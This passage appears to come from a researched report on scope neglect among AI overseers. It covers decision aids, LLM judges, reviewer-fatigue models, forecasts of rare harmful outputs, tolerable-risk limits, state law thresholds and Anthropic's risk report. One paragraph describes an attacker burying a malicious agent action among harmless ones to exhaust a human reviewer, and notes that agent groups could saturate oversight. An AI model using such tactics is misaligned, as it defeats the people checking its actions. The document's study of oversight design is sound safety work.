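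Toma and Bell tested two aids. The first showed two versions of the same programme side by side, identical except that one reached fewer people, had shorter effects or achieved only a step towards the goal. The second was a calculator that showed the yearly cost per beneficiary next to each price on the list. In the example above, a price of $3 million works out at $3,000 per person. If the programme reached only 10,000 people, the same price would be $300,000 per person, and an official about to choose $3 million for either version could see how different the two deals were. The calculator used only numbers the officials already had.

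Both aids raised sensitivity to scale. The table shows the elasticities and the increase in value they imply for a programme with 100 times the impact. People who responded proportionally would value that programme 100 times as much.

| Aid | Officials' elasticity | Officials' value for 100 times the impact | Public's elasticity | Public's value for 100 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 4.6 times as much | 0.21 | 2.6 times as much |
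| Calculator | 0.53 | 11 times as much | 0.38 | 5.8 times as much |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 15 times as much | 0.46 | 8.5 times as much |
| Both together | not tested | not tested | 0.60 | 16 times as much |

The side-by-side figures make officials' response to scale look smoother than it was. Officials always saw the highest-impact version of a programme next to one with 10, 100 or 1,000 times less impact. They clearly valued the highest-impact version more, but distinguished little between the three weaker ones. An approver who compares two harms this way may see which is worse but not how much worse.

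The calculator's effect on scope neglect is also less certain than the table suggests. In the public sample, which was large enough to analyze each feature separately, the side-by-side screen clearly made people more sensitive to the number reached, while the calculator clearly helped only with duration and type of outcome.

Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value people put on weak programmes, and hardly changed the value they put on the strongest ones. If harms follow the same pattern, an approver who compares a fault that injures 2,000 people with one that injures 20 will become less worried about the smaller fault and no more worried about the larger. That would help a company divide a fixed number of engineers between the two faults, but it wouldn't make an approver who is too ready to release a model more cautious.

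The benefit also lasted only while people were using the aid. Officials who had already used an aid were no more sensitive to scale when they valued the next programme without one, and this result was clearer in the larger public sample. Toma and Bell therefore recommend building such aids into the documents people use to make decisions, instead of using them as training.

These officials were probably more sensitive to impact than most. Only 13 per cent of those invited took part, and many had been recruited because they worked with evidence. The economist Markus Goldstein adds, in the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, that the survey captured something close to a first impression and left out the political pressures that affect real funding decisions. People who approve releases have more time than the survey allowed, but they also face commercial pressure, which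 the survey didn't include.

### Difficulty, callousness and preference

The calculator's success suggests that many officials cared about the number of people but didn't know how to turn it into a sum of money. If they had undervalued large programmes because they didn't care about the extra people, a calculator should not have helped, since it contains no photograph or story to make them more compassionate.

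Other results in the same research support this. Officials who felt surer of their answers or who judged programmes in their own field were more sensitive to impact. Among the public, people who did better on a short numeracy test were also more sensitive. Officials who spent longer on their answers were no more sensitive, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation. These are only correlations, but they are all what we would expect if the difficulty of the task made people less sensitive.

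People also seem to disagree with their own weak responses to scale. Toma and Bell asked another 250 Americans how much more a programme should be worth if its impact rose tenfold, and the most common answer was ten times. They expected other people's valuations to rise about ninefold. But at the elasticities Toma and Bell measured, a tenfold rise in impact makes a programme worth only about 1.6 times as much to the public and 2.1 times as much to officials. Fewer than one in ten people predicted a response that weak, even though they had just taken a version of the survey. So an overseer who responds weakly to scale probably won't notice doing so.

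However, even with both aids, the public's elasticity was only 0.60, so a good part of the gap remained. Preference may explain some of it, since an official can reasonably value a new programme for reasons unrelated to its size, or doubt that any programme is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Difficulty that the aids did not remove may also explain some of it, and the experiment cannot separate this from preference.

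One could also object that the aids prompted people to give the expected answer. When two descriptions differ only in the number of people reached, a cooperative participant may infer that the number matters and respond to it for that reason. Toma and Bell answer that participants didn't know which screens were the controls and had no obvious way to adjust their answers except by using the aid. That doesn't fully meet the objection, because the prompt comes from the aid itself. The stronger defence is that if people say a tenfold impact deserves a tenfold value, an aid that makes their answers more sensitive to scale moves them towards their own standard.

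However, there was weak evidence that the aids made officials pay more attention to how long a programme's effects lasted even where this mattered less. A similar calculator for AI harms would need an estimate of each harm's likelihood, and an approver could easily give a guess more weight because it came from a calculator.

### Why a number means more next to another number

The side-by-side aid is based on the work of the psychologist Christopher Hsee, who asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries (Hsee 1996). One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains the usual pattern in such cases. People who see only one dictionary value the undamaged one more, because anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad but few know whether 10,000 entries is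 a lot. People who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries, and they then care little about the cover.

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call these two situations joint evaluation and separate evaluation. In one experiment they review, people named a salary for a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

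| Candidate | Salary when people saw only this candidate | Salary when people saw both |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |

Seeing both candidates together rather than one at a time raised the salary people gave the more experienced one by $6,400 and barely changed the other's. People know the grading scale, so they can easily judge a grade on its own. Comparison helps them much more with a count of programs, which is harder to judge alone.

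Hsee and colleagues then predict how people will respond to a number judged alone, depending on what they know about it. Their three cases apply quite directly to overseers.

- If people know only that more is worse, their response will be nearly flat. A reviewer who reads that a fault affected 2,000 users, and knows nothing about other faults, is in roughly this position.
- If they know one reference point, they will treat everything on the same side of it as much the same. OpenAI's threshold for a severe harm could have this effect. An approver might see 5,000 deaths and five million as simply "severe".
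- If they know the best and worst possible values, their response will rise steadily between them, but less steeply when the range is wide. On a scale that runs from nobody harmed to human extinction, 2,000 injuries are very close to zero.

Most overseers fall somewhere between joint and separate evaluation, because they remember earlier cases. A rater who scores hundreds of answers a day can compare each one with earlier ones, but almost all of them are harmless, and none comes with a figure for the number of people affected. Raters who choose the better of two answers are already doing joint evaluation, but it can't make them sensitive to the number of people affected, because neither answer shows it.

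#### When comparison misleads

Comparing options side by side doesn't always improve people's judgment. In an example Marginal Revolution takes from Cass Sunstein, one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor offence, while the other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People favor the second candidate when they judge each alone, but tend to prefer the first when they see both. A voter could reasonably think that the comparison helped people see the importance of 4,000 more jobs, or that it distracted them from a sign of bad character. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) argues that the experiments don't settle which way of judging is reliable.

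Comparison could distract approvers in the same way. Some expert testers felt that the sycophantic update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but they had no number to support their unease, while the user tests produced numbers. Putting the two side by side might have made the testers' unease look even less important.

People can also overlook important numbers when they compare options side by side. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of programme evaluations in side-by-side tables. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Raising the number of people in the evaluation from 20 to 5,000 made them only about three points more likely to recommend it. They also tended to believe that programmes with large effects had been studied more rigorously, even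 though the researchers had varied effect size and rigour independently.

An approver who treated safety tests like this could badly misjudge the risk. A test with no failures in 20 independent attempts rules out only failure rates above about 14 per cent, while 5,000 attempts without a failure rule out rates above 0.06 per cent. The employees had 15 features to consider for each programme, so they may have skipped some that they would have used in a shorter table, but reports on AI models are usually much longer.

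Employees were also over ten points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table showed the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. A rise in a failure rate from 1 to 2 in a million is an increase of 100 per cent, or of 0.0001 percentage points, and an approver might well react differently to the two figures.

### Asking about one person first

Unit asking is meant to provide the benefit of comparison within a single request. People say how much they would give to help one child in a group of 20, then how much they would give to help all 20. Hsee and colleagues introduced the method in 2013 and found that it raised donations to the whole group. They suggested that the first question gives people something to compare the group with, and that people then feel they should be consistent.

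But larger donations to 20 children don't show that people have become more sensitive to scale. A researcher has to vary the size of the group and see whether donations rise more steeply with it. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), Maier, Caviola and colleagues did this in four studies with 2,045 people and found no evidence that people would give more to larger groups, whether the researchers asked about one person first or raised the number step by step. Unit asking produced a single increase that did not depend on the size of the group, so in the equation *V* = *k* × *N<sup>e</sup>*, it raised *k* and left *e* unchanged.

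In a fifth study, 537 people said how much they valued a benefit instead of how much they would donate. This time people did respond to scale, with or without unit asking, so unit asking probably wasn't the reason.

The method has also given mixed results in tasks closer to an approver's. In three experiments, 3,442 Americans imagined that they worked for an international aid organisation and rated projects to treat an infectious disease. In the first, people who had just rated a project for one or three patients were less motivated to support a second project for four patients than people who had not rated one (67 versus 72 on a 100-point scale). The second experiment found similar reversals for projects that helped 20 children or 20 adults, but no difference when the project helped both.

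The third experiment suggests why. People's motivation to support a project that would help 20 children rose from 82 to 87 when they first thought about one of those children, but it did not rise when the single child belonged to a separate project. People who have already supported one project may feel that they have done their part or used up some of the money. Johnson and Finkel, however, found a clear increase when they asked what the country should spend to prolong one American's life and then 100 lives, so for public spending the method can at least raise the total.

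If an approver first said how long they would delay a release to prevent one injury, they might accept a longer delay to prevent 2,000 injuries than they otherwise would. On this evidence, they would probably also accept a longer delay to prevent 20. That might help if the approver is too lax overall, but it would not correct scope neglect.

### Telling people about the bias

The simplest idea is to explain the problem to people and let them correct for it. In 2007 Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported testing this on 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania, who could again give up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and attracted more than $700,000 in donations.

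Among people who then read about one hungry girl, the lesson cut the average gift from $2.83 to $1.36. Among those who read statistics about hunger in Africa, the average was $1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it, a difference well within what chance could produce. The lesson made people more consistent only because they gave less to the girl. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic suggest that this is because analytical thinking can weaken a feeling but can't create one where there was little.

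The failed replication that FORRT records makes the finding much less certain, because if people don't favor an identified victim, there is no difference for a lesson to reduce. The lesson also didn't cover the difference between 2,000 victims and 200,000, so even a solid result would be poor evidence about whether people can be taught to respond to scale.

It is still a reason to be careful with training that only warns overseers about numbing. Such a warning could make a reviewer distrust their reaction to one disturbing conversation without giving them a better way to judge what 10,000 would mean. Toma and Bell's calculator increased sensitivity more because it gave people a method.

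### Pictures of risk and practice with probability

Pictures can help people compare risks when probabilities alone don't. In a survey published in 2001, Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham asked Americans how much they would pay to reduce their risk of dying in a car crash. People who saw the risks as an array of dots or on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by the same factor, offered more for larger reductions, while people with no visual aid did not reliably do so.

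For very small AI risks, the logarithmic scale would be more practical than the array. An array needs a million dots to show a risk of 1 in a million, which would fill 100 pages at 10,000 dots a page. A logarithmic scale can fit 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million on the same short line, but readers have to remember that each step is ten times the last. Adding familiar risks such as lightning would give them reference points, though the extinction surveys suggest that the choice of examples can also bias people's answers.

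Charts of large totals have a different problem when the aim is to make people care. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed each of 460 people one of three videos, all about five and a half minutes long, about hunger and displacement in Somalia. One told the stories of individuals and families, another used maps and charts, and the third alternated between the two. Viewers could then donate any part of a $2 bonus.

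Those who saw the stories gave $1.02 on average, those who saw the charts $0.86, and those who saw the mixture $0.75. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically reliable. Lee-Robbins and Adar had expected donations for the mixture to fall between the other two. They suggest that switching between people and data may have made the message less coherent. They note that in earlier research, charts designed to look more human, for instance by drawing one mark for each person, had only tiny effects on generosity.

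The experiment could not test whether charts make people less sensitive to scale, because all three videos were about the same crisis and viewers had no chance to give more for a larger one. A chart may reduce an approver's distress and still help them see that one fault harms 50 times as many people as another. That is probably a good trade for someone deciding which fault to fix first.

Training in probability has a better record than warnings about bias, but for improving forecasts rather than sensitivity to scale. In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began funding in 2011, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that a short course in probabilistic reasoning made volunteers' forecasts of world events more accurate. The same kind of course could plausibly help an approver who has to estimate the chance of a disaster.

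But the forecasters mostly predicted events that had a reasonable chance of either happening or not happening within months, and they could learn from the results. Approvers can't get that kind of practice with 1-in-10,000 catastrophes. Better probability estimates also wouldn't correct any tendency to treat a million deaths as little worse than a thousand. The link between numeracy and sensitivity in Toma and Bell's public sample is encouraging, but people who are good with numbers may differ in other ways. The aids had no lasting effect, which suggests that brief exposure to a better method isn't enough.

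### Whether a model makes a better judge

Developers increasingly use AI models to score other models' answers and to check what agents do. A model can read millions of answers without tiring, so it avoids some of people's lapses of attention. But it may still show scope neglect, since it learned from human writing and often scores one case at a time, as a human rater does.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Nine chat models rated how it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated each sum in a separate prompt, their ratings barely changed with the amount. The exponents (elasticities of the rating with respect to the sum) were between 0.01 and 0.37. Some models gave nearly the same rating to a few pence as to several pounds.

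The researchers then gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, more points of comparison. In one condition the models could see their own earlier ratings, and in another they rated all the sums in a single list. The last column shows what each exponent implies over the 60-fold range from the smallest sum to the largest.

| What the two models could see | Exponent | Rating of £12 compared with £0.20 |
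|---|---|---|
| One sum at a time | 0.16 to 0.20 | about 2 times as strong |
| One sum, plus their earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times as strong |
| All the sums in one list | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times as strong |

The same thing happened when the models rated percentage changes in a share price. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 when the changes were rated separately and 0.98 to 0.99 when they were rated in a list. The list also changed the form of the answer, which might have encouraged the models to spread their numbers out. But the response also became steeper in the condition with earlier ratings, which kept the usual form.

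This looks a lot like Hsee's joint evaluation, and is more complete than anything Toma and Bell achieved with people. But it may be less impressive than it seems, because a model given the whole list can identify £12 as the maximum, put it near the top of the scale and place everything else in proportion, without estimating how much £12 matters.

Scoring harms relative to the worst one in a batch would make a harm's score depend on what else was in the batch. Suppose a judge gives the worst harm 50 and scores the others in proportion to the number of people hurt. A fault that injures 2,000 people gets 50 if it is the worst in the batch, but only 0.1 if the batch also contains one that would injure a million. The scores are proportional within each batch, but they would mislead a developer who compared them across batches.

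There are other reasons the result may not apply directly to oversight. Marks and Vollberg asked about small sums of money and how the model itself would feel, whereas a model judge usually applies written rules to harm to other people. Only two models did the comparisons, and neither is among the strongest available now. The 60 to 1 range is also far smaller than the range from one injury to a million.

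Some models that gave flat ratings still made good decisions. In a separate task, the models chose between a gamble and a certain sum. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was worth less. The models may have done so much better here because each choice put two outcomes side by side. This suggests that a model judge that gives flat scores may still be able to tell a large harm from a small one.

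When rating sums separately, eight of the nine models reacted more strongly to gains than to losses of the same size. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to weigh a product's benefits against its harms. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 the highest possible score, but put equal losses only about halfway down the negative side of the scale. Comparing sums removed or weakened this imbalance in most of the tests and reversed it in one. Nobody yet knows whether the imbalance extends from small bets to injuries and deaths.

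### Which methods have the best case

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they make people or models more sensitive to scale, and by how closely the experiments resemble the work of AI overseers. The order near the middle is debatable, because it is hard to compare a method supported by one good experiment unlike that work with a method that is closer to it but has never been tested for its effect on sensitivity to scale.

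| Rank | Method | Evidence that it raises sensitivity to scale | Closeness to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparing cases side by side | Strong: it worked for officials and the public, and fits earlier research on joint evaluation | Fairly close for approvers |
| 2 | Calculating a figure per person | Good for overall impact, but unclear for the number of people alone | Fairly close for approvers |
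| 3 | Showing small risks as dots or on a logarithmic scale | Promising but narrow: a survey about car safety | Moderate, since approvers read estimates of risk |
| 4 | Having a model rate many cases together | Large effect, but in only two models and with small sums | Moderate for automated judges |
| 5 | Training in probability | Better forecasts, with no direct test of sensitivity to size | Moderate for approvers |
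| 6 | Asking about one person first | Weak: it can raise the response to every group by a similar amount, and sometimes lowers it | Distant, although some tests used policy decisions |
| 7 | Teaching people about the bias | Very weak: the original result lowered giving, and the effect behind it failed to replicate | Distant |

Side-by-side comparison mostly helps people rank harms, which overseers often need to do, for instance when red-teamers choose which of several weaknesses to investigate or a company decides which fault to fix before a release. It is less useful when an approver has a single model and must decide whether its risk is acceptable at all. The approver would then need something to compare it with, such as an earlier model or a past incident with a known toll, and the choice of comparison could change the decision.

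## What the evidence implies for the design of oversight

An overseer who has stopped reading requests needs a different remedy from one who reads every word but treats a million deaths much like a thousand. The table pairs each failure with a design that might prevent it. It leaves out side-by-side displays and calculators, which help people rank harms they already know about. Researchers have tried only two of the table's six designs on people, and neither in AI oversight.

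| Failure | Design | How far anyone has tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop reading | Send them fewer requests, chosen by expected harm | Simulation only | Some dangerous requests go through unseen |
| Reviewers come to expect nothing | Plant known dangerous cases | Experiments with people, on visual searches | Planted cases use up attention too |
| A tiny risk per case looks like no risk | Judge an answer as a policy for everyone who might ask | A study of seat belts; Anthropic uses the idea with Claude | Someone has to estimate who asks |
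| The harm is too rare for tests to find | Forecast it from small tests | Experiments on models, at modest scale | Forecasts fail if real use differs from the test |
| A million deaths weigh little more than a thousand | Set tolerable frequencies in advance | Long use in industry; inferred for AI | It needs a probability that nobody can measure well |
| Overseers see the danger and don't stop it | Block release by default above a limit, and let outsiders check | Partly in use; effect unknown | Delay, and outsiders need confidential access |

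### Spending a limited supply of attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a software guard that scores each action an AI agent proposes for risk. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the guard refers the rest to a human reviewer. Every referral tires the reviewer, including referrals of harmless actions, so the guard's own settings affect how reliable the reviewer is. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

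$$r(\ell) = \max\left(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\right)$$

where *ℓ* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, *C* is the reviewer's capacity, *s* is the reliability lost with each request beyond it, and *r*<sub>min</sub> is a floor. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60 per cent of them at the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

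Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and ten of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. If the guard refers all 200, the reviewer's average reliability is 38 per cent, so the reviewer catches about four of the ten. If the guard refers only the 50 riskiest, including eight of the dangerous ones, average reliability rises to 87 per cent and the reviewer catches seven. Two dangerous requests now go through unreviewed, but the total that gets through falls from about six to three.

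This works only if the guard is much better than chance. A guard that picked 50 requests at random would refer two or three of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer would catch about two, which is worse than referring everything. With these numbers, the guard has to refer at least five of the ten dangerous requests. If the reviewer can review the riskiest requests first, extra requests at the end do no damage in this model, because they tire the reviewer only after the important decisions. A team that reviews flagged conversations could work in this order, but it usually isn't possible when an agent is waiting for permission.

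Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest shares are high partly because Turan chose hard cases and labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary use, where nearly every request is harmless, the best share would probably be much lower.

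The study had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that referring everything is unsafe follows from that assumption and a guard that performs better than chance. The check on whether reviewers agree about what is risky used three personas played by a language model. They agreed only moderately, with the "pragmatic" persona calling 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one calling 45 safe. Turan acknowledges these limits, credits earlier work for the idea of a tiring reviewer, and proposes a study with real reviewers as the next step.

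Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives a rough idea of what such a study might find. At the testers' catch rates of 17 per cent early on and 5 per cent after 50 requests, the reviewer in the 200-request example would catch 0.8 of the ten dangerous requests if the guard referred everything and 1.4 if it referred only the best 50. Referring fewer requests helps, but more than eight of the ten dangerous ones get through either way. If real reviewers are anything like those testers, the guard should block the worst actions itself rather than rely on a person to refuse them. Asking people to approve whole plans may also use their attention better, since Claude's users reject plans far more often than single commands.

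An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that refers 88 per cent of routine actions lets the attack through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions, while one that refers 26 per cent starts to fail after about 100. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists the related danger that groups of agents will saturate human oversight faster than people can intervene.

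Turan's model doesn't account for how many people a catastrophe harms. It assigns a penalty of 50 to a missed catastrophe, 5 to a missed action that only needed approval, and 1 to a false alarm. Deleting one customer's records and deleting a million customers' records would both carry a penalty of 50, so a guard tuned to these penalties would have scope neglect built in. The obvious fix is to rank requests by expected harm. A 1 per cent chance of exposing 100,000 people's records would then rank above a 50 per cent chance of deleting one person's files. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents, and the guard would need a usable estimate of how many people an action affects.

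#### Planting cases with known answers

Sending a reviewer fewer requests doesn't help if they have learned to expect that nothing is wrong. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A similar approach has decent experimental support. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searches with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare.

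The benefit of planting test cases in AI oversight is inferred, but planting them also measures how well reviewers catch harms. If a company plants 60 dangerous commands and its staff block only 20, a month with few blocked commands is weak evidence that few dangerous ones were issued. In Turan's model, however, a reviewer can handle 25 cases a day, so five planted cases a day would use a fifth of that capacity. Planted cases also have to resemble real attacks, or staff will learn to spot only the planted ones.

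### Judging the policy instead of the case

A rater who scores one answer is helping to set a policy, because the developer trains the model on that score and the model then answers everyone who asks something similar. Anthropic applies this idea in its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The company asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to work out which way of responding would be best across all of them. It also says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

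Suppose ten million people a year ask a question about a poison, and one in a million of them means harm and would use the answer to injure one person. Answering them all would lead to ten injuries a year, even though each request is 99.9999 per cent likely to be innocent.

Since the benefits also grow ten-million-fold, someone calculating carefully would reach the same decision either way, but the total harm is harder to round down to nothing. In the seat-belt study mentioned earlier, Slovic and two colleagues gave a second group the risk over a lifetime of driving instead of the risk per trip. In that group, 39 per cent said they would wear a belt more, compared with 10 per cent of those who read the risk per trip. These were stated intentions from 1978 and concerned the readers' own safety, but they still support the idea that adding up a small risk makes people take it more seriously.

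No published experiment seems to show whether the instruction makes Claude's decisions more proportional, or whether human raters who followed it would score differently. Raters would also need help to follow it. A developer could check its logs for how many people ask a question and show raters the number next to each answer. The share of askers who mean harm would still be a guess, and the surveys on extinction risk suggest that guesses about tiny shares depend heavily on how the question is asked.

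### Forecasting failures that tests don't find

When a failure is too rare to appear in even the largest test, a developer can try to estimate its rate indirectly. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that uses each question's elicitation probability, the fraction of answers that would be harmful if the model answered that question many times. Testers can measure this probability before any failure has occurred in ordinary testing.

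The method then works in three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each question in a test set of perhaps 1,000.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the questions, then extend the line to the number of questions expected in real use.

Suppose the worst question in a typical 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, or 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst in a typical 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries, or 10<sup>−4</sup>. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds.

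| Number of questions | Exponent | Harmful answers to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The forecast suggests that with 100,000 different questions, at least one user will find wording that works about once in 60 attempts. A tester who saw only the first two rows might well call the model safe.

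The method did fairly well in trials on Claude models, using questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far out. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Erring high is better here, because a forecast that is too low gives approvers false comfort.

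The largest jump in these trials was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test questions to two billion answers a day is a jump of two millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far, but nobody has checked. They also drew the test questions and the "real" ones from the same pool, whereas actual attackers adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) likewise warns that a forecast goes wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. It proposes training models so that their worst failures follow the forecast more closely, and reports doing so with little or no loss of safety.

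Measuring *p* takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and correct for the difference. If the altered version gives a harmful answer once in 50 tries, and the original model is 20,000 times less likely to give that answer, the estimate for the original is one in a million. OpenAI instead estimates how often a behaviour will occur by simulating real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

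Forecasts can address failures to detect harms and, to some extent, errors about probability, but they don't correct people's numbness to the scale of a harm. Approvers therefore still need to see the expected number of people harmed alongside the rate.

### Limits that someone sets before the decision

A limit written in advance lets an approver compare one number with another, without having to feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. It can also help when people see a danger but don't act on it, if crossing the limit blocks the release unless a named person overrides the block in writing. OpenAI's approvers had no such rule for sycophancy.

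Safety regulators in other industries have used limits like this for decades. They plot the number of deaths in an accident, *N*, against *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people, and draw a line that a site must stay below. The line usually has the form

$$F(N) = \frac{A}{N^{a}}$$

where *A* sets the overall strictness and *a* sets how quickly the tolerable frequency falls as deaths rise. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave one point on such a line in its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. With *a* equal to 1, that makes *A* equal to 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. An accident with 500 deaths may then happen at most once in 50,000 years, and one with 5,000 deaths once in 500,000 years.

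The exponent *a* has the same role as elasticity, and a value of 1 means proportional concern. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites have used 2, which treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. Someone with an elasticity of 0.5 who drew the line by intuition would make it much too flat. All three lines in the table pass through the British point.

| Deaths | *a* = 0.5 (numb) | *a* = 1 (proportional) | *a* = 2 (averse to large accidents) |
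|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The AI system from earlier, with its 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, is 10,000 times over the proportional line and about 70 times over the numb one. So a limit can work even if its author is fairly numb to large numbers, as long as they start from a sensible limit for smaller accidents.

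Applying these lines to AI is an inference, and it is shaky in places. The British figure covers a single industrial site, while a popular model serves a large part of the world and might reasonably get a larger allowance, just as a country tolerates more accidents than a factory. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that the criterion is flawed even in the field it was developed for. A site that stays just under the line everywhere passes, even if it will kill more people on average than a site that fails because it slightly exceeds the line at one point.

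The biggest obstacle is estimating *F*. Engineers can count leaks and valve failures, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. As a compromise, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggested using tolerable risk to decide which abilities would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards, then testing for those abilities. Developers' safety frameworks are already mostly based on abilities. The latest *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk as something researchers need to work out.

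#### Where the law draws its line

California and New York define catastrophic harm from AI by a count of victims. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a higher threshold than California's SB 53, then amended it in 2026 to follow California's definition.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as passed | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
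| Or damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| From a single incident | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Deadline to report serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| In force | January 2026 | Never | January 2027 |

The harm also has to come about in certain ways. In California, a model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Under SB 53, the definition determines which risks a large developer has to cover in its published safety framework, but meeting it doesn't block a release.

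A fixed count treats harms on either side of it very differently. An incident that kills 50 people falls outside the definition and one that kills 51 falls inside. Forty separate incidents with 40 deaths each would kill 1,600 people without one of them qualifying. The amendment to New York's law therefore made it stricter about single events and gave up some room to add smaller ones together. (California does require developers to report some smaller harms, including any death or injury that results from losing control of a model.)

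The definition does not distinguish between harms far above its threshold, a weakness that Hsee's work predicts for any single reference point. Legislators may have good reasons to keep a definition simple, but a developer's own framework could set several thresholds, say at 50, 500 and 5,000 deaths, with a lower tolerable frequency at each. It could also count victims of the same fault over a year, as well as per incident. These proposals are again inferred from the psychology, and the yearly count would be difficult to apply because it is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a death than that an explosion did.

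### How a verdict of "low" comes about

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, is the clearest recent example of a company judging its own catastrophic risk. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model might act against its developer's intentions when the stakes are high.

Anthropic based that verdict on eight claims. Some concern how likely a problem is. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Other claims concern whether safeguards would prevent the resulting harm, and Anthropic is less confident about those. It considers catastrophic harm from that kind of misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

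The probabilities in claims like these are multiplied together, so small changes in each can matter. If, to use invented figures, there is a 2 per cent chance of hidden misalignment and safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time, the chance of both is 0.8 per cent. If the chance of misalignment is really 5 per cent, the chance of both is 2 per cent. Nobody can place a "low" risk on a frequency curve without saying what number "low" stands for.

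METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the verdict in Anthropic's risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

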